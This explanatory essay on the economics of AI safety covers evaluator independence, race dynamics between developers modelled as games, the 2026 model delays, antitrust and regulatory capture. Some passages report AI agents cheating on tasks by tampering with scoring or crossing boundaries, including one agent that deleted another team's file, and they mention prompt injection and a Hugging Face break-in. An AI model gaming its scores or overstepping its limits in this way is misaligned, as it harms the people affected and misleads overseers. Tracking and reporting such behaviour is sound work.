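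More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed an open letter on this problem, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no significant other business with the companies they assess, and no payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's separate, more detailed standard has "glaring loopholes". One is that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. Even unconditional funding can raise similar doubts. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 38% of its 2025 revenue was unrestricted donations from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, though it received nothing from the companies themselves.

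### What a public tracker can measure

Private organisations already supply some of the missing information. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that, when asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file another team was still using.

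Cheating rates varied widely between models, even those from the same developer. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A customer choosing an agent to work unsupervised would want to know these rates, but could not reliably infer them from the developer's name and would have had trouble finding them out alone. The results support the claim that buyers lack important information, but they also show that a government is not always needed to provide it.

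The tracker is itself a public good, so it is slightly surprising that a private firm, Gray Swan, pays for it. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and a well-known public ranking may bring in customers. This business model avoids the free-rider problem, but it also gives Gray Swan a commercial reason not to offend the companies it ranks. The firm has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

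The tracker's margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the model from one that cheats in half its runs, but too wide to rank it against close competitors. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A buyer therefore has to know which hazard matters for the job.

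Rare failures are harder to catch. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. Graders can also overlook cheating, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results from its automated cheating monitor as lower bounds. Gray Swan tests released models, so its rankings leave out those that companies use only internally. These internal models can harm outsiders too, as the Hugging Face break-in during an OpenAI test showed. Customers never choose between them, so only the developer or an auditor with inside access can supply information about them.

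### Two firms in a race

Even a developer that knows exactly how risky its system is may hurry because it expects its rivals to. Suppose two firms each choose between care and haste. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both are careful and 2 if both are hasty. A firm that is careful while the other is hasty gets 1. The remedy depends on how much a firm gains by being hasty while the other is careful.

| A firm's own choice | Other firm careful | Other firm hasty |
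|---|---|---|
| Care | 3 | 1 |
| Haste, if rushing ahead pays 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Haste, if rushing ahead pays 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

If the payoff for rushing ahead is 4, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing is better whatever the other firm does, so both rush and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by being careful. A promise to be careful is worthless because each firm gains by breaking it. Something, such as a fine for rushing, has to change the payoffs. Any fine above 1 makes care the better choice whatever the other firm does.

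If the payoff from rushing ahead of a careful rival is only 2.5, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each firm will be careful if it expects its rival to be, because 3 is more than 2.5, but will rush if it expects its rival to rush. With these numbers, care is worthwhile if a firm thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to be careful. A credible assurance may then be enough, and outside auditors could provide it by letting each firm see what the other is doing.

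In an early statement of this problem, Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argued that competition could push companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. When one company cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind and so have a reason to cut theirs, a pattern known as a "race to the bottom". The companies may finish in the same order as if they had all been careful, but with riskier systems.

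They listed five conditions that make cooperation easier. In the game, trust raises a firm's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. The other four conditions change the payoffs: a larger reward when both firms are careful, a smaller loss for a firm that is careful alone, a smaller gain from rushing ahead, and a worse outcome when both rush. The last of these helps because fear of a shared disaster can make care more attractive. If the payoff from rushing together is 1.5 instead of 2 in the stag hunt, care makes sense for a firm that sees only an even chance of its rival being careful.

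The argument assumes that being early is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about the market and the rules. They also ask why drug companies, which also have good reason to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies bear more of the cost of failure.

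### The delays of 2026

Two leading developers held back new models in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026) said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026, quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its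 weights, the files a thief would need to use the model. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

These decisions count against the strongest version of the race claim, that no company will slow down unless the others are forced to. In the prisoner's dilemma above, neither firm would be careful alone. Perhaps the delays hurt the companies less than the game assumes, or releasing a bad model would have hurt them more. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, so some of the extra care may have improved the product enough to make up for the delay. Executives may also care about safety for its own sake, as Askell and colleagues believed many did.

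The weaker claim that one company's restraint does little for everyone else is still defensible. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from a model and is uncertain, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The delay may help mostly by making Anthropic's model safer, or by making it easier for others to follow.

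Amodei wants more than voluntary restraint. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through his principles for legislation, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their own successors. Such a law would bind Anthropic and its American rivals but not Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Someone who expects alignment to be solved sooner could reasonably settle for a domestic rule.

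### When rivals agree to slow down

If companies could agree to be careful, they might not need a new law. But agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law, for good reason. If "care" in the game meant charging high prices and "haste" meant undercutting, the same numbers would apply to a cartel. Both firms would like to keep prices high, and customers benefit because they fail to. Askell and colleagues make this point with price wars, which are a collective action problem for companies but mostly good for the public.

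Firms may gain from an agreement even when there is no market failure for society as a whole. Suppose a safety pact raises two firms' combined payoff by 2, leaves customers worse off by 1 because products arrive later, and reduces expected harm to outsiders by 5. The total gain is 6. A price-fixing pact that brings the firms the same 2 but costs customers 3 produces a total loss of 1. A court has to look beyond the firms' payoffs to tell the two pacts apart, and the harm to outsiders is the hardest part to measure.

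On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). In a stag hunt, an executive who says "we would slow down if the others did" gives rivals the assurance they need to cooperate, but a cartel could form in the same way. Even if the subscribers lose, their suit gives executives a reason to avoid such statements, which makes it harder to solve a stag hunt through assurance.

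Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, asked antitrust experts whether such a waiver was needed. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators might, for example, treat shared testing methods more leniently than a joint decision to delay products. Askell and colleagues also stress that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on research.

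Guidance would help most if the firms are in a stag hunt, where they mainly need to know that the others will be careful and that talking about it is legal. In a prisoner's dilemma, guidance would let firms promise to be careful but wouldn't give them a reason to keep the promise. An exemption would have the same weakness unless it also let the firms enforce their agreement. A law that required the same precautions of every developer would penalize those that didn't take them, and the firms wouldn't need an agreement.

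## Government failure and the step from diagnosis to regulation

Government failure occurs when a public intervention misses its aim, or does more harm than good, because of the incentives or limited knowledge of the people who make and run it. For example, if a law required every AI developer to take the same precautions, the legislators who wrote it and the officials who enforced it would have interests of their own and would usually know less about AI than the developers do. Any public remedy for a market failure can go wrong in this way, so showing that the market fails is not enough to show that government should act.

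### Comparing two imperfect institutions

Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wrote in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"* (1978) that the inadequacy of markets is a necessary but not a sufficient reason for public policy. He wanted analysts to compare a market's visible shortcomings with the likely shortcomings of the proposed remedy, and he thought either could be worse, depending on the case.

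In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz attacked the usual way of making this comparison. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his complaint that economists compare a real, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one, find a gap, and conclude that the real one is inefficient. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare arrangements that could exist. Anyone who takes Guerreiro and colleagues' test-and-approve rule straight from their model to a legislature makes this mistake, because they are comparing real developers with an idealized official.

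In *Is Market Failure a Sufficient Condition for Government Intervention?*, the free-market economists Carden and Horwitz put the burden of proof on anyone who wants government to correct an externality. That person must show that neither entrepreneurs nor clearer property rights can correct it, and that the public solution fits politicians' incentives and would work better than the imperfect market. These demands are reasonable, but Carden and Horwitz make them only of people who favour intervention. Someone who wants to leave AI developers alone is also predicting how an imperfect institution will perform, and under Demsetz's comparative approach would have to defend that prediction too.

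### How public remedies go wrong

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of why regulation disappoints. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. This is now called regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

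Stigler thought that an industry with political power would usually rather have protection from new rivals than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. When he wrote, the American airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Railways used state law to limit competition from trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

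Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses so little. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, roughly $25 per person at the time. No one would organise a campaign over $25, but the gains went to a fairly small number of oil companies, each with a great deal at stake. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that compact groups can act together more easily than large, scattered ones. Not studying the quotas was what economists call rational ignorance, because a voter who did study them would still have had almost no chance of changing the result.

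Even a rule that does some good can protect the firms already in the market. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it much more easily than small ones. The bank safety rules that Congress passed in 2010 also had high fixed costs, and many small banks closed or were sold.

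An agency can also go wrong without industry influence. Firms can check their internal targets against profit, but a public agency has no such figure and often can't measure what it is supposed to produce. It therefore adopts substitutes, which Wolf called "internalities". The US Postal Service based postmasters' pay partly on how many employees and trucks they had, which rewarded them for running expensive post offices. In 1972 the head of the US Navy urged his commanders to meet their spending targets because he feared that underspending would shrink the next year's budget. An AI safety agency would be especially prone to this problem because nobody can count the disasters it has prevented, so it might judge its work by something easier to count, such as the reports it has collected.

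Wolf listed three other types of government failure: costs that rise unnecessarily, side effects the agency did not foresee, and unfairness in who gains from its power.

Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong, though. He admitted to having only a "modicum" of evidence, and ProMarket notes that events soon contradicted his claim. During the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States abolished much of the regulation that had protected truckers and airlines, and it adopted many environmental and consumer rules that business had not wanted. Capture is better treated as a risk that varies from rule to rule.

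### Is failure the rule in politics?

The economist David Friedman, in *Market Failure*, goes further than Wolf or Demsetz. He accepts that markets fail and argues that the concept itself counts against government. His argument has four steps:

1. Markets fail when people make decisions whose costs or benefits go mostly to someone else.
2. In private markets this is the exception, because producers are paid for most of the value they create and must pay for the labour and materials they use.
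3. In politics it is the rule. Voters, politicians, lobbyists and judges almost never bear much of the cost of what they do, or receive much of the benefit.
4. Market failure is therefore, on balance, an argument against government.

Coal policy seems to support his view. Economists have recommended taxing pollution for about a century. West Virginia has the power to correct this externality, but it subsidises and protects its coal industry instead, which worsens the pollution its residents breathe.

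But people who live with the smoke can still object to it, and governments do respond to pressure. Explaining why coal is too cheap helps build that pressure, so politicians' inaction so far is a poor reason to stop making the diagnosis. Some sceptics reply that the market will solve the problem before governments do, since a large unrealised gain is also an opportunity for profit. Radio stations, for example, could not charge listeners, so they sold advertising. This works when someone can collect the gain. It is harder to see who would collect it from the potential victims of an AI disaster, because they don't know who they are.

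Donald Wittman, another economist, rejects the third step. In "Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results" he argues that politicians compete for votes much as firms compete for customers, so a party that wastes voters' money gives its opponents something to campaign on. He adds that voters can be poorly informed without being systematically wrong, and that mistakes in different directions partly cancel out. The critique *From Friedman to Wittman* concedes some of this but objects that the mistakes don't cancel. A large body of research finds that people's beliefs about politics, and especially economics, are biased in consistent directions. Politicians who compete for these voters will offer them the policies they mistakenly want.

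Friedman is probably right that politicians bear fewer of the consequences of their decisions than shopkeepers do. But his conclusion doesn't follow for every case, because the second step of his argument describes ordinary goods. A judgment-proof AI developer doesn't bear most of the consequences of its decisions either. In a catastrophe, most of the losses from a bad decision by either politicians or developers would fall on other people, so Friedman's claim about the average case can't settle which group would do worse. His list also includes judges, so anyone who uses his argument against an AI regulator should have similar doubts about relying on lawsuits.

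### A diagnosis that fits everything

In *The Failure of Market Failure*, Zerbe and McCurdy (1999) raise a different objection, that the concept covers too much to be useful. A neighbour who plants too few flowers lowers the value of the whole street, and a slow driver delays everyone behind him. Both are externalities, but few people would want the government to regulate either. They write that analysts who can find a failure anywhere can justify any intervention they already favour. They compare the theory to the old medical belief in bodily humours, which led doctors to bleed their patients.

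In one of Zerbe and McCurdy's examples, pollution does $125,000 of damage and a device costing $100,000 would stop it. A rule requiring the device looks worth $25,000. But if the rule also makes the firm spend $26,000 on record-keeping, it leaves society $1,000 worse off, even though the officials are honest and cost nothing. Zerbe and McCurdy also deny that a market must fail before government should act. A government that finds a cheaper way to collect an existing tax should use it, whether or not any market has failed.

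Zerbe and McCurdy quote an earlier defence of the concept by the economist Gerald Faulhaber, who compared market failure to friction. Engineers know that friction is everywhere and ask how much there is. Zerbe and McCurdy would answer that an analyst who measures the size of a failure and the cost of fixing it is doing a cost-benefit study and no longer needs the label. That seems slightly too harsh, because the label helps in choosing what to try, even though it can't be used to decide whether to act. Disclosure, for instance, suits an information asymmetry better than an externality.

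The history of lighthouses further complicates the choice between markets and government. Private owners ran 22 of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales that Ronald Coase counted for 1820, although textbooks long used the lighthouse as an example of something only a government would supply, on the grounds that a keeper can't collect fees from passing ships. The Crown had given private builders the right to charge tolls, which agents collected in port according to a ship's tonnage. The Crown's role was essential, but it was much smaller than building and running the lights.

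### AI rules in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on politics. In August 2025 a group that included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules. This is influence by a concentrated interest, but much of the AI industry has been trying to prevent regulation, whereas the industries Stigler described wanted it to keep rivals out. Blocking a good rule is also a government failure, but it leaves the original market failure in place, so it gives no reason to think the market was working well.

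The industry is also divided. Anthropic has supported some rules that other companies oppose, including SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that the governor signed in September 2025. Critics suspect that established developers back such laws because smaller rivals will struggle to comply. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is unlikely to keep out start-ups. Its lighter treatment of small firms may fit Stigler's observation that politics gives them extra influence. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. A future law would deserve more suspicion if it required costly testing of every model, regardless of the developer's size.

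The European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, that were due to apply from August 2026. It explained that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. But more than forty European chief executives had asked that July for a two-year pause. The delay alone doesn't show whether regulators lacked knowledge or gave in to pressure from companies, but in either case the Union passed the law before it had the means to apply it.

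Governments' limited technical capacity constrains regulation and gives companies a route to influence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulatory capture need not involve corruption, because officials often depend on the industry's experts. It also reports that many policymakers and analysts, faced with hundreds of AI bills, now use commercial language models to interpret and even score them. The scores change with the prompt and the model, and the value judgements behind them are rarely visible. Some of these models come from companies that the bills would regulate. Governments can build their own expertise, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute, but testing a model is easier than deciding what every developer must do about the results.

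### Weighing a failure against its remedy

None of this shows that doing nothing is better. Suppose a market failure costs 100. A rule would remove 60 of that and cost 20 to comply with, so it gains 40 if all goes well. If the industry captures the rule, weaker protection and less competition together cost 50. With a 30% chance of capture, the expected loss is 15 and the rule still gains 25. At 90%, the expected loss is 45 and the rule loses 5. The rule is worth having if the chance of capture is below 80%.

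A government could also choose a rule that requires less of the government. Suppose a disclosure rule would remove only 30 units of the harm from the market failure, but would cost 5 units to comply with and do only 10 units of damage if captured.

| Chance of capture | Strict rule | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +25 | +22 |
| 90% | −5 | +16 |

The strict rule is better than the modest one only if the chance of capture is below 37.5%. With these figures, someone with a low opinion of government therefore has a reason to prefer the modest rule, but no reason to prefer no rule at all. Liability and compulsory insurance also shift some of the work from regulators to courts and insurers.

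Governments can also wait, and the value of waiting depends on whether the harm is reversible. Carvão and colleagues describe a well-known dilemma: governments can steer a new technology early on, when nobody knows its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, change is expensive. Suppose the 100 is an average, with an even chance that the danger is real and would cause 200 of harm, and an even chance that there is none. The strict rule removes 60% of any harm, and compliance and a 30% risk of capture together cost 35, so adopting it now gains 25 on average, as before. If a year's delay would settle the question and no harm could happen meanwhile, the government would adopt the rule only if the danger proved real. It would then gain 85, and because the chance of that is one half, waiting gains 42.5 on average and is better than acting now. But if more than about 29% of the harm that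 the rule could prevent would happen during that year, acting now is better.

Rules can be hard to reverse too. Wolf observed that public programmes have no reliable mechanism for ending them when they fail, and the airline regulator in Stigler's example lasted for more than forty years. This difficulty is a good argument for expiry dates and scheduled reviews. It is a weaker argument for waiting when the harm is a catastrophe, since a legislature can repeal a bad law.

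*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed a system meant to require less of government. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods of oversight. Officials would not need to know how to make a model safe, but they would have to be able to tell whether each regulator was meeting its targets and withdraw the licences of those that weren't.

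Regulatory markets resemble the Crown's tolls for lighthouses, but a ship's captain can see whether the light is on, whereas a private regulator that ignored a rare catastrophic risk would probably meet its targets for decades. Companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, so regulators would have a reason to be lenient, as do outside evaluators who hope to be invited back. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for frequent, measurable harms, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, than for catastrophes.

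### The American test for new rules

The United States already requires something like this comparison. As Lisa Robinson, a Harvard researcher, explains, Executive Order 12866 has required federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, was still applying the order in May 2026 (*Executive Order Submissions Under Review*, 2026). One way a rule qualifies as "economically significant" is by having an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. In February 2025, another order expanded the definition of "agency" to include independent regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission (Federal Register, 2025).

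Circular A-4 sets out how agencies should do the analysis. The Biden administration revised it in November 2023, but a January 2025 order (govinfo, 2025) directed officials to revoke that version and reinstate the one from September 2003. The 2003 version is close to what Wolf and Demsetz wanted. Under it, an agency should explain what problem makes a rule necessary. If the problem is a market failure, the agency should describe it, measure it where possible, and show that intervening is likely to do more good than harm. The agency should also consider alternatives, including leaving the matter to the courts or the states.

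An agency can meet the first requirement too easily. Zerbe and McCurdy mention a disputed 1994 standard for wind resistance in trailer homes, which regulators justified by citing both asymmetric information and externalities. Estimating what could go wrong is harder. An agency is unlikely to publish a figure for the chance that industry will capture it, so outsiders would have to supply one.

The January 2025 order also contains a "ten-for-one" rule, which requires an agency issuing a new regulation to identify ten existing ones to eliminate. A safety standard that passed the cost-benefit test could still stall if the agency had no more regulations it wanted to repeal. Neither the ten-for-one rule nor the cost-benefit test binds Congress or the states, so a law like California's SB 53 can pass without a cost-benefit analysis.
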